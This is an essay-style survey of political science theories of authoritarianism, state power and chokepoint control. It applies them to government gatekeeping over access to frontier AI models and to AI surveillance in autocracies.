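# Theories of authoritarian rule and government control over advanced AI

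## Authoritarian rule, state power and the power to decide who may use a technology

A government that can approve or refuse an AI model before its release may use that power to protect the public, or to stay in office. If a model can find exploitable flaws in software faster than the software's own engineers, officials who see it a month early can warn hospitals and banks to repair their systems before criminals get the same tool. They could also let friendly companies have the model and keep it from an opposition party, a critical newspaper or a firm whose chief executive has quarrelled with the president. It is a new question how much risk a society runs when its government acquires this power, but most of the tools for answering it come from older work in political science on how rulers gain and keep control.

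Arguments for and against government review of AI before release both start from the delay it creates. The Congressional Research Service told the US Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a review window could help agencies find earlier both vulnerabilities and ways a system could be abused. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration can extract concessions while a company waits for approval to release its product and earn revenue, perhaps for the public good at first and later to restrict speech. The piece describes this mechanism but doesn't say how often governments have used it.

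### Authoritarian regimes and authoritarian practices

Authoritarian rule is government in which rulers cannot lose power through fair competition and face few enforceable limits. The classic academic definition is more detailed. The Spanish political scientist Juan Linz wrote it in 1964 to describe Franco's Spain, which was neither a democracy nor a totalitarian state on the Soviet model. Franco's government held no free elections but left the Church, the army and private business some independence.

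Linz's definition of an authoritarian regime, which he and Stepan later restated in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, has four parts. Pluralism is "limited, not responsible", meaning that some groups may organise and press their interests but do not answer to voters. The regime has a characteristic mentality but no elaborate guiding ideology. For most of its life, it does not push the population into mass political activity. A leader or small group rules within limits that are "formally ill-defined" but quite predictable in practice. A totalitarian regime differs on all four points. It has almost no independent groups, a utopian ideology, constant mobilisation and a leader whom even insiders cannot predict.

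The category "authoritarian" was very wide. Linz and Stepan took ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 167 countries from 1978 to 1987 and set aside 42 stable democracies. Of the other 125, only nine had the worst possible scores throughout. The remaining 116, or 92.8 percent, would all have been labeled "authoritarian", so Linz and Stepan added further types, among them the "sultanistic" regime of unrestrained personal rule. A claim that some technology "leads to authoritarianism" could therefore mean many different things. For the control of AI, the most important part of Linz's definition concerns the limits on power. An official who refuses a permit on grounds that are in no law, but that every applicant understands, is exercising power as Linz described.

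A second weakness of regime labels is that they describe little of what an elected government does between elections. The political scientist Marlies Glasius proposed studying practices instead. *Taking off the blinkers* (Glasius 2018) defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions, in an organised setting, that sabotages accountability to the people under an actor's control "by disabling their access to information and/or disabling their voice". A single lie by a minister does not count, because it is not a pattern. One of her examples is Hungary's 2010 media law, which created a board controlled by the ruling party. The board did not formally censor anyone, but it could impose ruinous fines on broadcasters, and Hungarian media grew more cautious.

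Glasius separates authoritarian practices, which undermine accountability, from illiberal practices, which violate a person's autonomy or dignity. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (Glasius, 2018) illustrates both with the mass data-gathering of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Collecting private messages harms the people who wrote them, and keeping the programme secret harms accountability, because voters and their representatives cannot judge what they do not know about. On this view, blocking an AI model becomes an authoritarian practice when the government hides its criteria and leaves nobody able to contest its refusals. Blocking a dangerous model, or even a harmless one by mistake, is not authoritarian in itself.

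Some evidence suggests that the practice view fits AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six systems from conception to use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a predictive policing platform in China. They expected the features that enable abuse to differ sharply between regimes, but found the same ones in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations: police use of pooled administrative records, gaps in regulation, and human overseers who did not carry out their role. The researchers chose surveillance and policing systems with enough public documentation in English, so the study shows that such features occur in democracies, but not how common they are.

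### Despotic and infrastructural power

People who fear government control over who may use AI often say that it would make the state too strong, which can mean two things. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes despotic power from infrastructural power. Despotic power is what a state's leaders can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with a queen who can have anyone at hand beheaded, but whose subjects are fairly safe once out of her sight. A modern tax office cannot execute anyone, but it can assess and tax income at source without the earner's consent, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

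The two kinds of power vary independently, which gives four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: a medieval European kingdom | Bureaucratic: Great Britain |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: the Roman Empire | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

A feudal king governed through lords, clergy and towns that had their own means of enforcement. In the bureaucratic state, groups outside the government largely set the goals and an efficient administration carries them out. Mann's "authoritarian" category is narrower than Linz's. Under Mann's scheme, a dictatorship that cannot collect taxes outside its capital is imperial, though Linz would have called many such regimes authoritarian.

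Mann called modern democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". He had two reasons to think that infrastructural power does not simply turn into despotic power. First, infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with literacy, coinage, roads and the telegraph, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend since the early city-states of Mesopotamia. If state capacity by itself produced despots, the two should have risen together. Second, Mann judged that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society as fully as Britain did in the Second World War. He suspected that the dictatorships had given up some infrastructural power in exchange for not having to negotiate, though he offered no measurements in support.

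Mann also conceded that the more a state can do, the more binding rules it issues and the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even where it must still bargain with the powerful. This suggests that a government controlling access to AI could treat applicants very differently. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has lawyers, lobbyists and friends in the legislature to help it bargain, while a university group or a small start-up may have to accept whatever the government decides.

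Controlling who may use AI requires infrastructural power, including testers, secure computers and inspectors who understand the technology. Whether it adds despotic power depends on what officials must do to refuse permission. They are still negotiating with society in Mann's sense if they must cite a statute, give reasons and defend them before a judge, rather than simply make a phone call. Two governments could therefore run the same tests on the same models, yet only one might gain despotic power.

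### What counts as a gate

Gatekeeping authority, or the gate for short, is the formal or informal power to decide who may build, release, obtain or use a technology. It differs from ownership. Owning a railway does not by itself let a state forbid a rival bus service, while an aviation authority that has never built an aircraft can ground every one in the country. It also differs from exclusive use. A government that keeps nuclear weapons for itself has no private users to approve, whereas under a gate private holders keep the technology but depend on permission. Liability differs because it applies only after harm occurs. A developer can release a product without asking anyone, and a court may order compensation if the product injures people.

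In practice, the power to decide who may use a model overlaps with exclusive use of it. Security agencies that receive a model weeks before anyone else control access to it and, for those weeks, have nearly exclusive use.

A gate on AI can take at least six forms:

- A licence forbids anyone to build or release a model without permission. The James Madison Institute reads China's registration process this way, because it gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use.
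- Under pre-release review, officials examine a model before the public can use it, with or without a power to refuse. The American executive order of June 2026 asks developers for 30 days of early access and describes the arrangement as voluntary.
- Export control decides which foreigners may obtain a model or the chips that run it. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.
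- Control of computing power limits who may buy or rent chips, or what they may run on them. Enforcing it takes records of the kind that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to keep, with every job logged by the chip-hours it uses.
- Procurement rules make government contracts conditional. A comment in News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) tied sales to federal agencies to participation in the voluntary review.
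- A shutdown order withdraws a model already in use. The Congressional Research Service mentions one case, in which the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

A government may be able to control who can use a technology even if no law gives it that power. In June 2026 OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Companies may comply because they fear reprisal. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* suggests that the largest developers may also benefit, since such an arrangement makes them the government's "trusted partners" and excludes smaller rivals. The essay borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman the idea that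 whoever controls a chokepoint, a node that others cannot do without, can reward, punish and set the rules. This kind of control works only if there are few such nodes.

### Why few firms can build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. A model that qualified two years ago probably does not now. Building one takes enormous computing power, which analysts often count in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had use of the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion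 to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Nvidia took 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, Epoch AI estimates in *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations in *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a government that wanted to stop either of them could give an order to the cloud company without dealing with the developer.

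This scarcity makes it feasible for a government to control who may use advanced AI. A ministry can monitor five developers and five cloud companies, but not every programmer with a laptop. Scarcity also makes this power very unequal between countries. American firms or their subsidiaries hold all ten of those positions. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Most other governments could ban a frontier model from their own markets but could not prevent anyone from building it.

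The concentration has limits. Intel and Samsung both released 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

A more serious difficulty is what officials would measure. Proposals for regulation often identify models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and an American order of 2023, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. At a realistic working speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second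 each, 30,000 H100s, under 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Developers still need their huge stocks of chips, mainly for experiments before a final training run and for serving customers. A control based on the size of the training run could therefore miss a frontier model altogether, while one that named the developers and the companies that rent them data centres would probably cover it.

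## Does control of a key technology produce despotism?

Because so few companies make and own advanced chips, a government could realistically control access to AI. Long before computers existed, writers asked whether controlling such a chokepoint makes a government despotic. John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx both linked the despotic governments of Asia to irrigation, and the fullest version of their argument appeared in the 1950s.

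### Wittfogel's hydraulic state

The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that water management gave the rulers of ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India, Mexico and Peru their unusual power. Wittfogel, who had been a prisoner in Hitler's concentration camps, regarded Soviet and Chinese communism as a harsher form of the same system.

Wittfogel's argument starts with scale. A farmer and a few neighbours can lead water from a nearby stream with spades, and he did not expect despotism to follow from that. Dams, long canals and flood defences on a large river need thousands of workers. Flood defences could be most of the work. In 1900 Bengal had 97 miles of larger irrigation canals and 1,298 miles of embankments.

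A workforce of that size needs central direction. Someone has to keep registers of who can work, set quotas, summon the workers, march them to the site and feed them. In nineteenth-century Egypt, the government of Mehmed Ali called up everyone liable for forced labour in four 45-day shifts.

Wittfogel argued that directing work on this scale requires a permanent bureaucracy, and that the people who control it are "uniquely prepared to wield supreme political power", whether they started out as priests, war chiefs or water officials. The state could use the same registers and labour gangs to build roads, walls and palaces, to collect taxes and to raise armies.

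In Wittfogel's account, the bureaucracy then crushed its rivals. The state confiscated estates, enforced inheritance laws that broke up large fortunes, and made the main religion part of the government. Merchants and landowners could be rich but had no organisation through which to resist. Officials left much of village and family life alone because controlling everything would have taken more resources than it brought in. Wittfogel called this a "beggars' democracy" and considered its freedoms politically irrelevant.

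### Irrigation without a despot

China, one of Wittfogel's main examples, does not fit the sequence well. In a review of the book, Mattick (1958) cited the Chinese scholar Wu Ta-k'un, who observed that the oracle bones, China's oldest surviving writing, often mention rain and water but have no words for canals or dykes. Large canals and dykes first appeared between 481 and 256 BC, long after a despotic state had formed. Wittfogel could reply that existing rulers sometimes took over the waterworks, but that would only support the claim that irrigation strengthened despots, not that it created them.

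The anthropologist Edmund Leach questioned the need for central direction in *Hydraulic Society in Ceylon* (1959). The ancient kings of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, left huge reservoirs and canals tens of miles long. But one of the largest systems grew piece by piece over more than a thousand years, so no ruler had to plan it or find the labour for it all at once. Most villages also had their own small reservoir, which the villagers maintained themselves, even after the kingdom collapsed.

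Wittfogel mentioned Bali as a place where peasants had to work for the *subak*, the local irrigation association. In *Priests and Programmers* (1991), the anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that farmers ran these associations and agreed on planting dates at a network of water temples. Farmers upstream could have taken all the water they wanted, but cooperating helped them control pests, which starve when neighbouring fields lie fallow at the same time. In the 1970s the Indonesian government urged farmers to plant as often as possible, and pest outbreaks and water shortages followed. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later simulated 172 subaks along two rivers, with each subak copying whichever neighbour had the best harvest. The simulated subaks developed coordination much like that of the real temples without a central planner.

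Economists who have tested Wittfogel's theory consider such cases exceptions. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender argue in *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2012) that locally run systems tend to be short-lived, and that a ruler or landlord can take one over by guarding the stretch of canal nearest the river. Some exceptions have lasted for centuries, since inscriptions mention Balinese subaks as early as the eleventh century. Still, a few exceptions cannot show whether irrigation favoured autocracy on average.

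### A statistical test

Bentzen and colleagues compared countries by how much irrigation would help them rather than by how much they irrigate, because autocratic governments may have built more canals. They used United Nations data on climate and soil to calculate each country's "irrigation potential", the share of its arable land on which irrigation would more than double the harvest. Egypt scores 1, Jordan 0.54 and the United Kingdom 0. They compared this share in 160 countries with the Polity index, averaged over 1991 to 2010, which runs from −10 for the least democratic countries to +10 for full democracies.

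Countries with full irrigation potential scored 9.7 points lower than countries with none, and irrigation potential alone accounted for 23 percent of the variation between countries. The gap was usually about 7 points once the economists allowed for continent and for factors such as arable land, oil production and income. The published version, *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), puts the gap at about 6 points. *Agriculture and Development* (Wingender, 2014) reports a similar pattern within countries, with less favourable views of democracy in regions that have more irrigation potential.

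This is good evidence of a link, but the measure is indirect. Its correlation with actual irrigation was only 0.31 among 312 premodern farming societies. Later history also mattered a great deal. With the same controls, the gap was 11.4 points among countries that were never colonies and 5.8 among former colonies. India, one of Wittfogel's own examples, has held competitive elections for nearly all of its independent history. One of the economists told ScienceNordic that North Africa is less democratic than Europe largely because of how its people farmed. The working paper is more cautious, noting that Sweden would not turn autocratic overnight if its climate became like Egypt's.

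The economists also explain the link differently from Wittfogel, arguing that rich landowners monopolised water and good land and later had the means to oppose democracy. Consistent with this, irrigation potential predicts unequal landholding. The working paper quotes a geographer who visited Persia in the 1920s and described wealthy families buying desert, building a water system and reducing the tenants who came for the water to "virtual slavery". Private families controlled the water in that case, so a state that does not take control of a chokepoint may leave it to someone else.

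### Crops that a tax collector can find

Irrigation also made harvests easier to predict. Egyptian officials could estimate the harvest, and therefore the tax, in advance by measuring the height of the Nile flood. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily officials can see and record what people own and do. Surnames, standard weights and land registers made societies more legible, which helped states tax and conscript people. The disasters Scott studied, such as Soviet collective farming, required not only legibility but also an extreme faith in planning, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist.

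Some crops are much easier to tax than others. Farmers harvest grain in a short season and have to store it for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry the grain away. Cassava stays in the ground until someone needs it and rots soon after harvest. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference explains why states arose in some farming regions and not in others. In their view, rulers who could seize grain created a surplus by taking it, whereas the usual explanation is that productive farming created the surplus first, which could then support rulers and soldiers.

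Mayshar and his co-authors tested whether growing cereals leads to hierarchy, using data on more than 1,200 precolonial societies. Because a state might force its subjects to grow grain, they relied on how much better cereals would grow than roots on each society's land. Growing cereals led to more complex hierarchies and came with heavier taxes. Societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm at all, and fertile land by itself made no difference. After 1492, crops that crossed the Atlantic changed which plants grew best in most countries, and hierarchy increased where cereals gained an advantage over roots. The researchers call their tests imperfect, but several independent sets of data support the same conclusion.

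These results concern how states arose, and a state that can tax is not necessarily despotic. In Mann's terms, grain gave rulers infrastructural power. In the economists' model, farmers are better off under a selfish ruler than among bandits, partly because the ruler commits to taking at a lower rate. That benefit depends on the ruler keeping the promise, because a ruler who can raise the tax after the harvest is in much the same position as a bandit.

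### Monopolies of weapons and communications

By the twentieth century, rulers could monopolise much more than water and grain. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), listed six traits that fascist and communist dictatorships had in common:

1. an official ideology that covers all of life
2. a single mass party, usually led by one man
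3. police who rule by terror
4. a near-complete monopoly of mass communications
5. a near-complete monopoly of effective weapons
6. central direction of the whole economy

Friedrich and Brzezinski thought modern technology had made it possible for governments to monopolize communications and weapons. An eighteenth-century crowd with muskets had some chance against an army, but a crowd with rifles has little chance against one with tanks.

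The main criticism of the list is that it describes Hitler's and Stalin's regimes at their height without explaining how such regimes arise or change. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors gave up mass terror but kept the party, the censors and the planned economy, and the list offers no good way to classify the resulting regime. No single trait identifies a dictatorship either. Friedrich and Brzezinski accepted that constitutional states also have a near-monopoly of weapons, and Denmark and Norway were democracies with state broadcasting monopolies from the end of the Second World War until the 1980s.

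Taken together, these theories suggest five features that could make a technology useful to a ruler.

| Feature | What a ruler could gain | Older example | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | An organisation that can do other work too | Dams and embankments | Very large, but private companies run it |
| A source few people control | Power to cut off everyone else | The head of a canal | A few developers and cloud companies |
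| Visibility | Knowledge of who has what | The height of the Nile flood | High for data centres, low for a model on a private computer |
| Ease of seizure | Power to take it or stop its use | Grain in a store | High before release, low once copies spread |
| Force or reach | Power to defeat or silence opponents | Tanks, broadcasting | Depends on what opponents can get elsewhere |

Before a frontier model is released, officials know where it is and can prevent its owner from using it, as they can with grain in a store. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them, and no government can collect all the copies.

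### Three gates on communication

Press licensing in England, typewriter registration in Romania and government control of German radio allow a rough historical test. If control of a technology produces despotism, limits on rulers should have weakened after these controls began. All three cases involve communications, so they provide little evidence about weapons.

**English printing.** For most of the period from the 1530s to 1695, English printers needed official approval before they could publish. The Licensing Act of 1662 allowed printing only in London, Oxford, Cambridge and York and limited the number of master printers to twenty. The Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, helped hunt down illegal presses and in return kept a profitable monopoly. In 1664 the government executed the printer John Twyn over a book that justified rebellion.

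Rulers clearly valued the power to license printing. When the old controls collapsed in 1641, many pamphlets attacking Charles I appeared, and Parliament brought licensing back for its own use only two years later. But licensing did not make the Crown despotic. James II had it and still lost his throne in 1688, and Parliament placed new limits on the monarchy the next year, while licensing was still in force. The licensing act was temporary, and the House of Commons let it expire in 1695, complaining more about the Stationers' monopoly and intrusive searches than about free speech. Writers still risked prosecution for seditious libel, but only after they had published.

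**Romanian typewriters.** In 1983 the government of Nicolae Ceaușescu required anyone who owned a typewriter to get a permit from the police and give them a sample of its type every year. The secret police could then trace an anonymous leaflet to a particular machine. In Scott's terms, the decree made a small and common device legible. It cannot have produced the dictatorship, because the communists had held power since the 1940s and Ceaușescu had led them since 1965. Here despotism came first and the gate followed. It did not save him either. In December 1989 protests spread from the city of Timișoara to the capital, the army changed sides, and Ceaușescu fled within a week. The decree may well have frightened people out of writing leaflets, but nobody can count the leaflets they never typed. (Modern censors have much better tools, a subject for a later section.)

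**German radio.** Radio is the most informative of the three cases because control of it changed hands while the technology stayed the same. The governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, supervised broadcasting, introduced pro-government political news and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared Nazi support in places with better and worse radio reception. Reception depended largely on transmitters and terrain, which helped them separate the effect of broadcasts from other local differences.

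The Nazi share of the national vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930. While radio broadcasts favoured the republic, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to campaign for him. Radio then helped the Nazis in the March election, the last with competing parties, in which they won 43.9 percent of the vote.

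The Nazis could use the radio stations at once because Chancellor Franz von Papen's government had brought them under direct state control in 1932. Radio had worked against Hitler until President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, so it did not put him in office, but it then helped him consolidate power. The German case therefore supports a narrower claim than Wittfogel's: state control of a key technology can help a new government destroy a democracy, even if an earlier government used that control to defend it.

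Adena and colleagues also found that, after the takeover, Nazi radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. These effects depended on what listeners already believed. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there had been little of it.

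## How many supporters a ruler needs, and where the money comes from

Every ruler needs some people's support and the money to keep it. Hitler, for example, benefited from radio only after a few powerful men had agreed to make him chancellor. Selectorate theory is about how the number of supporters a leader needs affects what the leader does in office. Rentier-state theory is about what changes when a government can fund itself without taxing its citizens. AI could matter for both because it might let a ruler rely on fewer people and might bring in money that does not depend on most people's work.

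### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, gives the fullest statement of selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) had already presented a version of the mathematics. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and it describes every political system by the size of two groups.

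The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say, even nominal, in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the group of supporters the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how large a winning coalition must be. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen ministers, generals and regional bosses.

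A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as bribes and contracts, which go only to chosen people. Suppose a leader has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. With 50 supporters, the cash is worth the same to each of them as the public good. With 100, it comes to only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. Leaders who need many supporters therefore provide public goods, even if they care nothing for the public, because it is the cheaper way to keep their jobs.

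Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count state-granted monopolies among the private goods. They also say that many African governments bought all of their farmers' crops at a low fixed price and then handed out cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A higher price would have helped every farmer, whereas officials could give the subsidies to some and refuse them to others. Permission to release an AI model could work the same way. A safety rule that applies to every developer is a public good if it prevents accidents, but permission that officials grant at their discretion is a private good that costs the treasury almost nothing.

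### What loyalty costs

The size of the selectorate matters because supporters who desert a leader take a risk. A challenger needs their help to win, but may drop them afterwards in favour of people he likes better. He cannot make a binding promise to keep them, and the more people he can choose from, the more likely he is to replace any one of them.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how much this fear is worth to a leader. It leaves out public goods and personal loyalties, and it assumes that supporters value money in simple proportion to its amount. The leader has a budget R each year and pays the coalition a total of m, so each supporter gets m/W. Supporters value a payment next year at d times the same payment now, where d, the discount factor, is less than 1. If the leader pays the same amount every year, a loyal supporter's place is worth

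(m/W) / (1 − d).

A challenger can promise to spend the whole budget in the first year, which would give each of his backers R/W. From the second year on he is the leader himself and pays out only m. A supporter who changed sides has a W/S chance of a place in his lasting coalition. The challenger's offer is therefore worth

R/W + (W/S) × d × (m/W) / (1 − d).

The leader has to pay just enough to make these two amounts equal. Setting them equal, multiplying both sides by W(1 − d) and solving for m gives

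m = R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S).

With a budget of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Share of the selectorate the leader needs (W/S) | Least the leader must pay in total | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 182 | 818 |
| 0.25 | 129 | 871 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 890 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 899 |
| 0.005 | 100.5 | 899.5 |

A leader who needs the support of half the selectorate must spend almost twice as much as one who needs the support of a hundredth of it. The formula holds only when the leader needs about half the selectorate or less. Above that share, a leader can survive by preventing the challenger from assembling a coalition, and many of the model's results reverse.

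The amounts depend heavily on how patient the supporters are. With a discount factor of 0.5, the leader would have to pay 667 at W/S = 0.5 and 503 at W/S = 0.01. The leader can pay patient supporters less because they care more about the places they might lose in later years.

### If AI replaces supporters

Suppose AI does some of the work that a leader now needs people to do, so the leader needs only half as many essential supporters. Under the first set of assumptions, a leader who needed half of the selectorate would need a quarter, and the bill would fall by 29 percent, from 182 to 129. A dictator who needed one person in a hundred would need one in two hundred, and the bill would fall by less than half a percent. The dictator would save so little because the bill was already close to 100, and the formula never gives less than that.

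So in the model, elected leaders have more to gain from shedding supporters than dictators who already rely on very few. But AI would not necessarily shrink a democracy's winning coalition. A prime minister who replaces half of the civil service with software still needs as many votes as before. To need fewer, the government would have to rig the count, keep opponents off the ballot or ignore the result. The 29 percent measures the leader's incentive and leaves out what everyone else would lose. In the $1,000 example, a leader whose coalition shrinks from 100 people to ten stops providing the public good altogether.

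A dictator's supporters can also gain from a smaller coalition, if they stay in it. If ten people in a selectorate of 1,000 share the payments, each gets about 10. If the leader drops five of them, the other five get about 20 each, because the total hardly changes. But nobody wants to support a purge without knowing who will survive it. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) concludes that a leader has to carry out a purge before the coalition can react. Its example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 and called the country's leading officials to a meeting six days later. He announced that he had discovered a plot, which was probably fictional, and read out 68 names one at a time as guards removed those who would not leave. Those who remained cheered him. The government later executed 22 of the accused.

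The leader would like a small coalition drawn from a huge selectorate, the group of people with a formal say in choosing the leader. In practice, this means universal suffrage with rigged elections. Members of larger coalitions have reason to resist a reduction in size, since a leader who needs many supporters must work harder to please them. People outside the coalition always want it to be larger.

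### Can anyone count a dictator's supporters?

The theory's tests have drawn more criticism than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reported that countries with larger coalitions had higher incomes, faster growth, better public health and less corruption. To measure coalition size, they gave each country a point for each of four conditions:

- The regime is not military.
- The chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
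- The post is open to people outside a ruling family.
- Political parties compete.

All four come from the data behind the Polity index of democracy. A dictator who depends on ten people could get the same score as one who depends on ten thousand.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, also found that the statistical method left out a relevant variable, so effects attributed to coalition size could have come from other parts of democracy. The original team accepted the criticism but reported new tests in which coalition size still predicted most of what governments provided.

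Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, raised three objections to using the theory for autocracies. They doubted that "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much where there are no formal rules for succession, or where nobody follows them. In China, for example, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally elects the top leaders, but in the 1980s retired elders with no vote could force a general secretary out. Gallagher and Hanson also thought the measures of both groups were flawed, which casts doubt on the findings about how long rulers survive. Finally, they thought the model's assumptions were so restrictive that the selectorate concept had become less useful than it was in earlier work on Communist politics.

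*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) answers the complaint about measurement with an indicator built from the data of V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates democracies and autocracies. It generally performed better than eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. This does not settle the first objection, because if nobody in a dictatorship knows whose support is essential, outside experts cannot count those people reliably either.

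Researchers also disagree about whether a small coalition makes a ruler secure. Some argue that a handful of powerful insiders can restrain a dictator better than a large group can, because a few people can act together more easily. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, whose work V-Dem summarised in a policy brief, argue that a regime's survival depends on the diversity of its supporters as well as their number. These criticisms most weaken the theory's comparisons between dictatorships, the comparisons that would be most useful for judging AI. They have much less effect on its contrast between leaders who need millions of votes and leaders who need a few dozen colleagues.

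### AI surveillance and ruling coalitions in 65 regimes

*When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026) examines whether AI lets dictators rule with smaller coalitions. In its account, dictators tolerate parties, legislatures and elections because these institutions help them learn who is disloyal and give important people a reason to cooperate. Facial recognition and predictive policing give dictators another way to learn who is disloyal. Powerful insiders who know the ruler is watching talk less openly to each other, find it harder to bargain as a group and become easier to discard.

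The study follows 65 authoritarian regimes in Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the former Soviet Union from 2000 to 2023. It combines an index of the spread of AI surveillance with expert ratings of political parties. It compares each regime with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography or colonial history. It also adjusts for changes that affected every regime in the same year, such as a worldwide recession.

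Regimes that adopted AI surveillance tended to have smaller ruling coalitions afterwards, more personal rule and fewer opposition members in the legislature. Party elites became more united behind the leader. However, the ruling party's local branches grew stronger, which Martínez Pérez interprets as a shift in the branches' role from sharing power to controlling territory. On this evidence, rulers shared power with fewer people at the top but still relied on a local organisation of people.

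The pattern fits selectorate theory, but it is a correlation. A president who has already decided to push rivals aside has a good reason to buy cameras, so the planned purge could have led to the surveillance. A rebellion or a new security chief could also lead to both. Comparing the same regime at different times does not rule out these causes, because they change over time too. Stronger evidence would come from a case where surveillance arrived for reasons unrelated to the ruler's plans, such as a supplier cutting its prices in some countries before others.

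The study examined governments that use AI to watch people, not governments that decide who else may use AI, and its sample contains no democracies.

### Taxes and the threat of revolt

A ruler also needs money, and people who supply it can ask for something in return. English kings were supposed to get Parliament's consent for new taxes. Charles I governed without a parliament from 1629 to 1640 by raising money in other ways, including a levy for warships that he extended to inland counties. He had to call Parliament again when he could not pay for a war against the Scots, and its members demanded limits on his power before they would help him.

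Taxpayers have a stronger position if they can hide their wealth or take it abroad. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix uses this point to explain why rich people accept elections. He argues that people who can move their assets to another country have less to fear from a majority that wants to tax them. Owners of land or mines cannot take their property with them, so they have more reason to support a dictatorship that will protect it.

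People with little to tax may still be able to threaten a revolt. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that this threat can lead a rich elite to give poor people the vote. The elite could instead promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it may break the promise once the threat has passed. The vote makes the promise credible because it lets them defend their share later. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who extended the vote in 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

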